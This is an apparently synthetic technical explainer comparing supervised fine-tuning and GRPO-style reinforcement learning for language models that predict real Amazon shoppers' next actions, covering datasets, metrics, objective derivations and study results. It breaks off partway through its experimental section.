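# Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning for Models That Write a Rationale and Then Act

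## The task, the data and the two ways of training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) are two ways to train a language model further after its general training on text. In SFT, the model learns to reproduce recorded examples. In RL, the model produces its own attempts, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use both methods to build agents, which operate websites and other software one step at a time. Many agents write a short reason, called a rationale, before each action.

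Comparing what the two methods teach is easier with a record of the right behavior, which logs of online shopping provide. Since 2025, researchers at Amazon, Alibaba and several universities have trained models to predict a real shopper's next action, partly because a good simulated customer would let a company test a page design without waiting for real visitors.

### One step from a real session

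Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, give a small example from Amazon's logs. A shopper searched for "disney gift" and got a page of results. The model receives that page, along with the earlier part of the session (one person's continuous visit to the site). It has to write a rationale and then an action in JSON, a text format that other software can parse. What the person really did next was search again, for "disney gift card". A correct output could look like this, with an invented rationale:

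```json
{
  "rationale": "These results are too broad. I want a gift card.",
  "action": {
    "type": "type_and_submit",
    "name": "search_input",
    "text": "disney gift card"
  }
}
```

An action consists of a type and, usually, some arguments. Lu and colleagues allow three types: `type_and_submit`, `click` and `terminate`. `click` takes the name of the element to click on. `terminate` takes no arguments and means that the shopper closes the browser window without buying.

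The model receives the page as simplified HTML, the markup that defines a web page, without its scripts and styling. Every link, button and text field has a readable name, such as `columbia_shirt.view_product`, built from the names of the elements around it. According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shop-R1*, a page can offer hundreds or thousands of clickable elements, so predicting that the shopper will click is much easier than predicting which element. A search query is harder to predict in one respect, because the model has to write it instead of choosing from a list.

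Write $o_t$ for the observation at step $t$ (what the page shows), $r_t$ for the rationale and $a_t$ for the action. The model then has to learn the mapping

$$f(o_{1 \ldots t},\; a_{1 \ldots t-1},\; r_{1 \ldots t-1}) = (r_t,\; a_t).$$

The model receives everything seen and done so far, with the reasons for each action, and predicts the next reason and action. The past actions are the real person's, so if the model gets step five wrong, it still receives the person's true step five when it predicts step six. This makes the task easier than simulating a whole visit unaided.

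Some versions of the task add a description of the shopper. *Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) supplies a persona, drawn from surveys and interviews, that covers demographics, personality and shopping preferences. The basic task has changed little since. *ShopMind* (2026) still describes a simulator as predicting the next action from a user profile, a history and the current shopping context, though it adds an explicit model of the consumer's changing state of mind.

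### Completing a task or behaving like a person

An agent that shops on someone's behalf can use the same output format for a different purpose, which is to meet a user's goal. WebShop, a text-based practice shop for agents, gives the agent an explicit goal in advance. Its extension, *ShopSimulator* (2026), also lets the agent ask a simulated user what they want. If our shopper had told such an agent to buy a Disney gift card, clicking on the first suitable card would have been a good move. The route matters little as long as the purchase fits the request, though a short route is usually better.

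A simulator of that shopper should search again, because the shopper did. It should also reproduce hesitation, detours and typing errors, and it should often leave without buying anything. In the data of Lu and colleagues, 27,433 of 31,865 sessions (86%) end without a purchase, so an agent with a strong tendency to complete a purchase would get the ending wrong most of the time. *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* (Tang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) calls task completion "goal-oriented" and simulation "process-oriented". It points out that a simulator also has to reproduce repeated comparison of products, which a task agent should avoid.

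Simulation has no single correct answer because people in the same position do different things. Two shoppers with the same page and the same history may take different next steps, and one shopper might act differently on another day. Lu and colleagues mention typos and half-random clicks that even the same person may not repeat. The log contains only one of the possible actions. When the researchers gave the "disney gift" step to Claude, Anthropic's language model, without training it on the task, it clicked on a gift card in the results. Many real shoppers would presumably have done that too, but the prediction was wrong for this shopper.

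Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the aim as learning the "distributional tendencies" of shoppers, meaning how often people in a given situation take each possible action. A persona can narrow the range of likely actions, since a bargain hunter and an impulse buyer behave differently, but it won't narrow it to one. In mathematics, by contrast, where much of the current RL methodology originated, a final answer is either right or wrong.

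### ShopCART and OPeRA

Most of the shopping experiments use one of two datasets, both collected on Amazon. They differ enormously in size.

| | ShopCART, in Lu and colleagues | ShopCART, in Zhang and colleagues | OPeRA, full | OPeRA, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 31,865 | 52,137 | 692 | 527 |
| Users | 3,526 | — | 51 | 49 |
| Actions | 230,965 | 178,828 (examples built from the sessions) | 28,904 | 5,856 |
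| Rationales by the shoppers | 0 | 0 | 604 | 207 |

ShopCART comes from the traffic logs of users who had opted into a beta feature and agreed to data collection. Zhang and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues as their source, but the two session counts in the table differ, and the Shop-R1 paper does not explain why. Results from the two papers may therefore rest on different samples. The mix of actions also differs. Terminations make up about 12% of all actions in the counts of Lu and colleagues, but 27% of the test set used by Zhang and colleagues, who balanced their examples by action type.

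OPeRA is a much smaller but much richer dataset. To build it, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) recruited 84 people to install a browser plugin and shop normally for four weeks; 51 contributed at least one session. After certain actions, such as adding a product to the cart, the plugin had an 8% chance of opening a window that asked participants why they had done it. Their answers are the 604 human-written rationales. The personas come from a survey that participants completed and interviews that some of them gave.

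Two-thirds of the actions in the full OPeRA dataset are scrolls. The filtered version drops scrolling, tab switching and page navigation. Of the remaining actions, 86.3% are clicks, 10.2% are text inputs and 3.6% are terminations. OPeRA also separates some steps that ShopCART combines, such as typing a query and clicking the search button.

Some features of OPeRA reflect the researchers' choices more than the shoppers' behavior. The team started a new session after a gap of 78 minutes or a click that signaled intent to buy, and discarded sessions with fewer than five actions. For privacy, the plugin did not record checkout pages, so a "purchase" is a click on a button such as "buy now", and the data does not show whether the order went through.

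Only 207 of the 5,856 filtered steps (3.5%) have a reason given by a human, while SFT on rationales needs one at every step. For ShopCART, Lu and colleagues generated the rationales afterwards. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the page, the shopper's action and examples of real customers thinking aloud, and asked it for a plausible reason. The Customer-R1 team filled the gaps in OPeRA in the same way. So most of the rationales in the training data were written by a model that already knew the action, and Lu and colleagues do not present them as the shopper's actual thoughts.

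### Scoring the predictions

**Exact-match accuracy** is the share of steps at which the predicted action matches the person's action in every part: the type, the element and any text. In the running example, predicting a search for "disney gift ideas" would score zero, as would predicting that the person closes the browser. Lu and colleagues compute the accuracy within each session and then average over sessions, so that long sessions don't dominate. Zhang and colleagues require typed text only to have a similar meaning. The two groups' percentages therefore measure slightly different things, and their samples also differ.

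Exact match is an awkward measure when there is no single correct answer. As a made-up example, suppose 40% of shoppers in a given position would refine their search, 35% would click on one particular gift card and 25% would leave. A model that acted in those proportions would agree with a randomly chosen shopper 34.5% of the time, since $0.40^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.345$. A model that always refined the search would agree 40% of the time, so it would score higher even though it simulated the group much less accurately.

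Accuracy also depends on the mix of actions in the test set. Because `terminate` has no arguments, a model that answered `terminate` at every step would be exactly right on 512 of Zhang and colleagues' 1,879 test examples (27%), but on only 40 of the 902 scored steps in the OPeRA benchmark (4%). These floors help in interpreting any accuracy figure.

**Macro-F1** guards against this kind of one-sidedness, at least for action types. For each type, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that type that were right, and recall is the share of the real cases that the model identified. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either one is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. In the OPeRA benchmark, 786 of the 902 steps are clicks. A model that always predicted a click would get the type right 87%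 of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 31%, because it would score zero on inputs and terminations. Macro-F1 does not measure whether the arguments are right, so a model can score well even if it always clicks the wrong button.

The **session-outcome score** covers only the last step, where the shopper either clicks a purchase button or leaves. Lu and colleagues report an ordinary F1 score. The OPeRA and Customer-R1 papers report a weighted F1, which averages the scores for the two outcomes, weighted by how common each is, so the numbers are not comparable across the two datasets. In both cases the model has the person's real history up to the final step. A good score therefore shows that the model can tell when this shopper is about to buy or leave, but not that it can bring a whole simulated visit to a realistic end.

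### How SFT and RL use the same logs

In SFT, the training program goes through a recorded session and raises the probability of each recorded token (a word or a piece of a word) given everything before it. Lu and colleagues apply this only to the tokens of the rationales and actions, because the model doesn't need to learn to write web pages. At the "disney gift" step, SFT makes Claude's after-the-fact rationale more likely, and then the JSON for "disney gift card", without using the model's own guess.

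In RL, the model receives a page and a history and writes an output, and a rule compares the action with the log. In the Customer-R1 setup, the model earns one reward if the action matches completely and another if the output has the required format. Neither reward depends on matching a reference rationale, so the model can reach "disney gift card" through any reasoning. Zhang and colleagues add partial credit for near misses and a reward for confident rationales. They also don't use Claude-written rationales as targets in this stage.

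Both methods use the person's recorded action as the answer key, but their training outputs come from different sources. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes SFT as training on a fixed set of outputs that people selected, and online RL as training on outputs sampled from the current model. In Shop-R1 and Customer-R1, each sampled output covers only one step, so the model never sees how a shop would respond to its choice.

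Both papers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeekMath introduced. For each prompt, the model samples a group of outputs, and the reward rule scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If only one of four outputs is a match, it gets about +1.73 and the other three get about −0.58 each. Training then makes outputs with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. It also limits how far the model can move in one update and penalizes drift from a reference model.

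SFT usually comes first and RL second. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), whose method many later projects have followed, began with a "cold start" on thousands of worked examples and then alternated between RL and further SFT. It also describes R1-Zero, an earlier version trained with RL alone. R1-Zero learned to solve hard mathematics problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

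The reason to begin with SFT is stronger in shopping tasks. An untrained model will rarely produce the exact button name or query by chance, and if every attempt in a group scores zero, GRPO has no signal to learn from. Zhang and colleagues argue that SFT first shows the model what a well-formed button name or search query looks like, which would be hard to learn through RL with sparse rewards. Tang and colleagues likewise describe imitation as the common warm-up for RL. Most studies of "SFT and RL" in this field therefore compare SFT alone with SFT followed by RL, and some experiments also test RL alone.

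## What each training objective rewards, in theory

SFT and RL can use the same recorded action as the answer and still lead to different behavior, because they maximize different quantities. In the notation used here, $q$ is everything the model receives at a step, $r$ is a rationale, $a$ is an action, $a^*$ is the recorded action, and $p$ denotes the model's probabilities.

### The loss in supervised fine-tuning

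For one recorded step, the SFT loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded rationale and action together. It splits into two parts:

$$-\log p(r, a^* \mid q) = -\log p(r \mid q) - \log p(a^* \mid q, r).$$

Each part is a sum over tokens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes SFT as a per-token update and RL from human feedback as tuning whole responses. If the rationale has 60 tokens and the action has 20, the rationale supplies three-quarters of the terms. Most of the action's tokens are brackets, quotation marks and field names, which the model soon predicts with near certainty, so they add almost nothing to the loss. The shopper's decision may occupy only two or three tokens, such as the action type and the start of a button name.

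The number of terms is only a rough guide, since a token matters for as long as it is hard to predict. But the wording of a rationale stays hard to predict, because there are many ways to write that some search results are too broad. A model can therefore lower its loss by imitating Claude's phrasing more closely without getting any better at predicting what shoppers do.

Claude knew the action when it wrote the rationales, so a rationale often reveals the action. After "I want a gift card", a search for "disney gift card" is fairly easy to predict. Most of the uncertainty about what the shopper will do is then in the model's choice of rationale, $p(r \mid q)$. A low loss on the action tokens therefore doesn't show that the model can predict the action from the page.

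### The expected value of an exact-match reward

In the simplest version of RL, the reward $R$ is 1 if the sampled action equals $a^*$ and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_r p(r \mid q) \sum_a p(a \mid q, r)\, \mathbf{1}[a = a^*] = \sum_r p(r \mid q)\, p(a^* \mid q, r) = p(a^* \mid q).$$

The inner sum has only one nonzero term, and the last step sums over the rationales. So the expected reward is the total probability that the model takes the person's action, across every rationale it might write. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for reasoning and answers when exactly one answer string counts as correct.

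Suppose the model writes "These results are too broad" 30% of the time and then makes the shopper's search with probability 60%. The other 70% of the time, it writes "This card looks fine" and makes that search with probability 10%. The total probability of the shopper's search is $0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.25$. Training can raise this probability by making the first rationale more common or by making the search more likely after either rationale. The gradient that Zhou and colleagues derive has a term for each of these changes.

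The derivation covers only the exact-match part of the rewards in Shop-R1 and Customer-R1, and not the different weights they give to different actions.

### What the logarithm changes

SFT on actions alone, without rationales, would maximize $\log p(a^* \mid q)$, where RL maximizes $p(a^* \mid q)$. For a single example the two push in the same direction, since the logarithm rises whenever the probability does. The strength of the push differs:

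$$\nabla \log p = \frac{1}{p} \nabla p.$$

Likelihood training multiplies the gradient of the recorded action's probability, $p$, by $1/p$. This factor is 100 when $p$ is 1% and 2 when $p$ is 50%. It is therefore largest for actions that are rare in the model's predictions, though in a reasonably trained model those will mostly be rare in the log too. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites SFT as a kind of RL with a reward of $1/p$ for reproducing the recorded output and zero for anything else. It also describes DFT, a method that cancels the factor by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability.

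GRPO falls somewhere between the two. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular algorithms maximize some increasing function of the success probability. For REINFORCE, the basic RL algorithm, the function is $p$ itself. For rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on its own successful outputs, it is close to $\log p$. For GRPO, in an idealized form with large groups, it is $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the corresponding weights on $\nabla p$, which come out as follows:

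| Probability of the recorded action | Expected reward, weight 1 | GRPO, weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | Likelihood, weight $1/p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32% | 1 | 17.7 | 312.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

The same paper tests how much this matters by training an image classifier on ImageNet, where exact likelihood training is possible. The classifier improved steadily with likelihood training. With REINFORCE and a reward of 1 for the right class, it made little progress from its low starting accuracy, even with very many samples per image.

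SFT with a rationale is not quite likelihood training on the action, though. The probability $p(a^* \mid q)$ sums over all rationales and the training example contains just one of them, so

$$\log p(a^* \mid q) \;\ge\; \log p(r, a^* \mid q).$$

SFT maximizes the right-hand side, which is a lower bound on the left. The gap is $-\log p(r \mid q, a^*)$, which is zero only if the model would always give exactly this rationale for this action. With a thousand equally likely phrasings, the gap is $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$. SFT can therefore raise the bound by making the action more likely, or by making the model more likely to give Claude's rationale for it.

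*Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) arrives at the same gap in a different way. It treats training on a reference text as fitting the model to a distribution that puts all its probability on that text, and compares such distributions with the distribution of the model's own successful outputs. For a single reference text, the divergence between the two distributions equals the gap above.

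A model flexible enough to reproduce the joint distribution of rationales and actions also predicts the actions correctly. Action predictions can suffer when the model is too small, or trained too briefly, to learn both well.

### One situation, three possible actions

Suppose that in one situation 60% of people click on a particular gift card, 30% search again and 10% leave. Ignoring rationales for now, let $p_c$, $p_s$ and $p_l$ be the model's probabilities of clicking, searching and leaving.

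Likelihood training maximizes $0.6 \log p_c + 0.3 \log p_s + 0.1 \log p_l$. At the optimum, a small increase in any of the three probabilities must raise this objective by the same amount, so $0.6/p_c = 0.3/p_s = 0.1/p_l$. The only probabilities that satisfy this and sum to 1 are 60%, 30% and 10%. A model that samples from these probabilities makes the same choice as a randomly chosen person with probability $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 46\%$.

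The exact-match reward has the expected value $0.6 p_c + 0.3 p_s + 0.1 p_l$. This is linear in each probability, so moving a given amount of probability from searching to clicking always raises the expected reward by the same amount. The optimum is to click every time, which matches what 60% of people do.

| Policy (click / search / leave) | Matches a random person | Average log loss | Departures per 1,000 simulated visitors |
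|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 46% | 0.90 | 100 |
| 98 / 1 / 1 | 59.2% | 1.85 | 10 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 60% | infinite | 0 |

Always clicking is the better policy for making a single best guess, such as when preloading the next page or maximizing exact-match accuracy, but it is a poor way to simulate a crowd. If a redesign raised the share of people who leave from 10% to 20% and lowered clicks to 50%, the best single guess would still be a click. The reward-optimal policy would therefore be the same for both designs, and the company could not use it to detect that more people were leaving.

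A model with the right shares can also match 60% of people if the user takes its most likely action instead of sampling. The shares can't be recovered from a model that always clicks, because it has lost the information needed to do so. By this argument, likelihood training is the better objective for both purposes, at least when it succeeds.

Decoding settings can make the comparison less clear. Zhang and colleagues sample at a default temperature of 0.6, and temperatures below 1 make likely outputs more likely. If one token determined the action, a model that had perfectly learned a 60/30/10 split between actions would choose them 73/23/4 at that setting, and its match rate would rise from 46% to 51%.

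As for GRPO, Davis and Recht argue that the choice of increasing function doesn't change the optimum of a sufficiently flexible model. Their argument assumes that each question has a fixed set of correct answers, as in mathematics. Shopping has no such set, so the function matters. In the 60/30/10 case, always clicking is still optimal under idealized GRPO. With three equally common actions, choosing a single action is no longer optimal, because it scores 1.05 on the $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ scale, while an even spread scores 1.23. So GRPO doesn't always drive a model to one action, but it does when that action has a clear majority.

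### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Researchers often describe SFT as minimizing the forward KL divergence and RL as minimizing the reverse. Write $s(a)$ for the share of people who take action $a$. The two divergences between people and model are

$$\mathrm{KL}(s \,\|\, p) = \sum_a s(a) \log \frac{s(a)}{p(a)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, s) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{s(a)}.$$

The SFT loss equals the forward divergence, on the left, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the model. In the example the constant is 0.90, which is the loss of a perfect copy. The forward divergence is infinite for a model that always clicks, because it gives zero probability to things some people do. The reverse divergence counts only what the model does, so for the same model it is only $\log(1/0.6) = 0.51$. This is why people call the forward direction "mode-covering" and the reverse "mode-seeking",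 where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

It would be easy to conclude that RL ends up always clicking because it uses the reverse direction. That isn't right. If the target were the people's shares, both divergences would be zero at a perfect copy, and a flexible model would learn the same thing either way. What differs is the target. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, set out the standard derivation for RL with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ that keeps the model near its starting point $p_0$. Maximizing that objective is the same as minimizing the reverse divergence from

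$$p^*(a) \propto p_0(a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\bar{R}(a)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\bar{R}(a)$ is the action's average reward. With an exact-match reward, $\bar{R}(a)$ is simply $s(a)$. The people's shares enter as rewards in the exponent, and a small $\beta$ magnifies the differences between them enormously.

Suppose RL starts from an SFT model that reproduces the 60/30/10 split exactly. With $\beta = 1$, the target is 68% clicks, 25% searches and 7% departures. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is 97.5% clicks. Zhang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, which makes the target practically 100% clicks. A penalty this weak may stabilize training, but it would not preserve the original split if training reached its optimum.

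The direction of the divergence does matter when a model cannot match its target. Chen and colleagues simulated this with two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for a new task. When the model had a single peak, learning the new task through the forward divergence removed 0.64 of the overlap with the old curve, and learning it through the reverse removed 0.70. When the model had two peaks, the forward divergence removed 0.12 and the reverse left the old curve largely intact. The simulation was about forgetting, but it also suggests that the term "mode-seeking" is a poor guide to what an objective will do unless we know what shapes the model can take.

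### Groups without a success

All of this assumes that RL gets a usable signal, which is not a given. Within a group of sampled outputs, GRPO gives output $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R + \delta},$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The small constant $\delta$, which Wang and colleagues include in Customer-R1, prevents division by zero. If every output in the group has the same reward, every numerator is zero and the rewards have no effect on the model. This happens when all the attempts fail and also when all succeed.

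Zhang and colleagues found that their 3-billion-parameter model, before any training on the task, got 0.32% of actions exactly right. Take eight independent samples per group as an illustration. The chance that a group contains at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0032)^8 \approx 2.5\%.$$

So about 39 out of 40 groups would contribute nothing to learning the action. *ANCORA* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, uses the same expression for the chance of a hit.

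The 2.5% figure is a best case, because it assumes that every step has the same 0.32% chance of success. Some steps are much easier than others, and any such unevenness lowers the share of useful groups. For example, if all the successes fell on 1% of the steps, with a 32% chance per attempt, just under 1% of groups would contain a success.

At an accuracy of 15%, up to 73% of groups would contain a success, which is the reason for starting with SFT. SFT works even when the model never succeeds, because it raises the probability $p$ of the recorded action however small $p$ is, and the $1/p$ factor makes the update larger when $p$ is small. Davis and Recht say of models that never produce a correct answer that "no sophisticated implementation of policy gradient can circumvent this constraint." Partial credit and format rewards do create differences within a group that has no exact match, but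 the model then learns the format or the action type, not which button the person clicked.

### Rewards that would teach a distribution

Always clicking is optimal under one particular reward, but RL can use others. In forecasting, a scoring rule gives a forecast a score once the outcome is known. The rule is strictly proper if reporting one's true beliefs has a higher expected score than any other report. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses this condition to train forecasting agents. The logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome and the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, are both strictly proper. The exact-match reward isn't proper, because a forecaster who believes the probabilities are 60/30/10 does best by reporting a click with certainty.

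A small change fixes this. *SanSi* (2026), which trains a model to choose among listed options, subtracts the probability that the model gave to its choice:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[a = a^*] - p(a).$$

The expected reward for an action is now $s(a) - p(a)$. If the model always clicks, the average reward is −0.4 for a click and would be +0.3 for an occasional search, so training moves probability toward searching. When the model's probabilities reach 60/30/10, the average reward for every action is zero and the probabilities stop shifting. SanSi shows that the average gradient follows the Brier score.

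RL improved only slightly on ordinary supervised training. In three runs it reached accuracies of 71.6%, 71.7% and 71.7%, against 71.3%, 72.6% and 72.0% for supervised training. Its calibration error, the mismatch between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was lower each time (0.064 against 0.079 in the third run). *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives a reason not to expect larger gains when the right label is known, which is that training directly on the scoring rule reaches the same optimum without sampling noise. RL is necessary when the log shows only whether the chosen action worked and not what would have worked instead.

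A shopping log contains the label, so for predicting actions alone there is no obvious reason to prefer RL with a proper score to plain SFT. The rationale is the reason to sample, but it also makes $p(a)$ hard to compute, because $p(a)$ becomes a sum over all possible rationales, which are too many to list.

One way around this needs only samples. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) estimates the Brier reward from a group of $M$ sampled actions and one observed outcome $y$:

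$$\hat{R} = 2\,\frac{n_y}{M} - \sum_a \frac{n_a\,(n_a - 1)}{M\,(M - 1)}.$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of samples that chose action $a$. The estimate is twice the share of samples that match the outcome, minus the share of sample pairs that match each other. The second term penalizes repetition. In the example, always clicking scores $2 \times 0.6 - 1 = 0.2$ on average, and copying the shares scores $2 \times 0.46 - 0.46 = 0.46$. The paper applies this to a model that picks from fixed options, but the formula doesn't require fixed options, so it could in principle score shopping actions reached through different rationales. Typed queries would need a rule for when two texts count as the same. Shop-R1 and Customer-R1 have no comparable penalty.

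The maximum-likelihood paper instead tries to maximize $\log p$ using samples. Its method, MaxRL, averages the gradient over only the successful samples. With $T$ samples, this follows the gradient of the first $T$ terms of a series for $\log p$, so the weight on $\nabla p$ is $(1 - (1-p)^T)/p$. In a maze task, MaxRL with 16 samples per prompt did better than GRPO with 128. On mathematics problems, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's accuracy and its answers stayed more varied.

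In simulation, the number of samples can determine whether the model keeps a less common action. With the MaxRL weight and $T = 8$, the optimum in the 60/30/10 case is about 68% clicks, 32% searches and no departures. At that point, adding a little probability to leaving would raise the objective at a rate of $0.1 \times 8 = 0.8$, while adding it to clicking would raise it at about 0.89. With $T = 16$, the optimum is roughly 62/31/7. An objective designed to approximate likelihood can therefore drop an action that one person in ten takes if the groups are small.

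Likelihood-based rewards avoid sampling the action. The model writes a rationale, and the training program computes how probable the recorded action is after it. Zhou and colleagues use this probability, $p(a^* \mid q, r)$, as the reward. It has the same expected value as an exact-match reward, with less noise, and therefore the same optimum of always clicking. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared it with the log-probability. Here are their results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, a set of mathematics problems:

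| Reward | Accuracy, most likely tokens | Accuracy, sampled | Perplexity of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
| Probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |

Perplexity is lower when the model gives the right answer a higher probability, and 1 would mean the model was certain of the right answer. The log-probability reward produced a model that spreads probability across answers. This model loses accuracy when it samples an answer, but not when it picks the most probable one, and its perplexity is much lower. The pattern resembles the 46% and 60% in the shopping example.

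The probability and log-probability rewards also differ on long outputs. If the model gives each token of a 300-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-14}$, which is too small to be a useful reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, recommends log-probabilities for long references for this reason. In the experiments of Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the probability reward barely improved the Llama model on written proofs. The log-probability reward did as well as SFT, but the reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, so the training was in effect SFT. Most shopping actions are short enough that the probability reward doesn't become too small.

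A subtler problem concerns what a rationale is for. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, show that the average log-probability over the model's own rationales is a lower bound on the quantity of interest:

$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim p(r \mid q)}\left[\log p(a^* \mid q, r)\right] \;\le\; \log p(a^* \mid q).$$

Two simulators that both act 60/30/10 can receive very different rewards. The first writes a vague rationale and then picks an action at random in those proportions. The second commits to an action in its rationale ("I'll look for something cheaper") and always follows through. The average log-probability on the left is −0.90 for the first and minus infinity for the second, because a committed rationale gives the recorded action zero probability whenever the person did something else. This reward therefore favors rationales that leave the decision open,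 which is the opposite of what one would want from an explanation. JEPO reduces the problem by averaging the probabilities over several rationales before taking the logarithm.

The bound still worked well in practice for predicting the next reply in a conversation. Gandhi and colleagues found that it raised the mean log-probability of the real reply to −1.24, compared with −1.72 for SFT. Two human annotators preferred its replies to the real ones 49.75% of the time, compared with 47.25% for SFT, but that difference is too small to mean much with 100 samples. RL with a language model judging similarity to the real reply did far worse. With reasoning, the mean log-probability fell to −10.2 and the replies won no comparisons.

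Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, report nearly the opposite. They rewarded a simulator for replies that a judge found hard to tell from the real user's. People picked the simulator's replies over the real ones 57% of the time in chats and 50% on Reddit. A log-probability reward did worse according to a language model judge, and the team left it out of the human test. But they had dropped the term that directly raises the probability of the real reply, one of the two terms in Gandhi and colleagues' gradient, so this is not a clean test of the full objective. Judging replies one at a time can also miss a simulator that always clicks, because each click looks plausible when most people click.

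Other methods train the model to state its confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a reward for correctness with a proper scoring rule for the stated probability. In the shopping case, such a model would ideally answer "click, 60% sure". This is more informative than "click" alone, but the model still always clicks, and its answer doesn't show how the other 40% splits between searching and leaving.

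Even if a score is proper, the rest of the algorithm may undo that property. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) points out that proper rules with the same optimum can give different signals in finite samples under group-relative training. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a particular concern because the divisor can depend on which person's action was logged. This changes how much weight each person gets, which can move the optimum away from the true shares.

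### How far the formulas apply to real models

The 60/30/10 example assumes many people in exactly the same situation, but in a real log, nearly every combination of page and history occurs only once. On such data, a sufficiently large model could maximize both objectives by memorizing each recorded action and giving it a probability of 1. A model learns something like 60/30/10 only if it treats similar situations alike, and the formulas don't determine which situations it will treat as similar. This is especially a problem for SFT, because a model that maximizes its objective on the training data may be badly overconfident on new shoppers, particularly after several passes over the same sessions (Zhang and colleagues make four).

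The RL results describe an endpoint that training may never get near. Shop-R1 runs RL for 500 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, two hundred times lower than in SFT. A short run from an SFT model might sharpen its choices only a little. It might also change whatever is easiest to change, perhaps the format or the most common action, well before the model learns to find the right button. The derivations also all concern a single step with the person's true history, so they leave out the errors that accumulate when a simulator continues from its own actions.

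## Experiments on recorded shopping sessions

Three studies supply most of the evidence on how SFT and RL change a model's predictions of real shoppers. Lu and colleagues compare SFT with prompting, in which a model gets instructions but no training on the task. Zhang and colleagues, who built Shop-R1, and Wang and colleagues, who built Customer-R1, also train with RL, both alone and after SFT. All three teams use small open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Their exact-match accuracies are:

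| | Lu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 7 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
| Data | ShopCART | ShopCART | OPeRA, filtered |
| Prompting | 4.25% | 0.32% | 7.32% |
| RL alone | — | 1.01% (binary reward) | 24.72% |
| SFT | 17.26% | 16.76% | 35.14% |
| SFT, then RL | — | 16.55% (binary reward), 27.72% (full reward) | 39.58% |
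| Always `terminate` (calculated) | at least 12% | 27.2% | 4.4% |

SFT beats prompting by a wide margin in all three studies, and RL after SFT usually improves the results further. But the RL gain in Shop-R1 is less impressive than it looks, because about 80% of the additional correct answers are terminations, and a program that always answered `terminate` would score almost as well as the full method.

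### Training and test data

Lu and colleagues held whole sessions out of training and scored every action in them except the first, which has no history. They trained with a single pass over the data.

Zhang and colleagues made 176,949 training examples and 1,879 test examples from their larger sample of ShopCART. After SFT, they ran RL with one of two rewards. The binary reward gives credit only for an exact match. The full reward also gives credit for valid formatting, the right action type, a confident rationale and text close to the person's. It gives by far the most credit for button names and search queries.

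Wang and colleagues scored their model on 902 steps from OPeRA and gave it each shopper's persona. Their SFT stage ran for 2,000 updates with 64 examples each. If each example was one step, that is about 26 passes over the training data, enough that the model could easily have overfit. Their RL stage made two more passes, with larger rewards for harder actions.

Neither RL team states whether it split the data by session or by step. If steps from one session were in both the training and test sets, the scores would overstate performance on new sessions. In both studies, the model trained with SFT and RL also received more training than the model trained with SFT alone. Neither team reports a control with SFT extended to match, so part of the gain could come from the extra training rather than from RL.

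### SFT against prompting

Lu and colleagues prompted 17 models on ShopCART. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 11.86%, just ahead of a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 11.69%. A small Llama model scored lowest, at 2.93%. SFT on sessions with Claude-written rationales raised Qwen2.5-7B from 4.25% to 17.26%, 5.4 points above DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. The difference is much too large to be due to chance ($p < 10^{-10}$).

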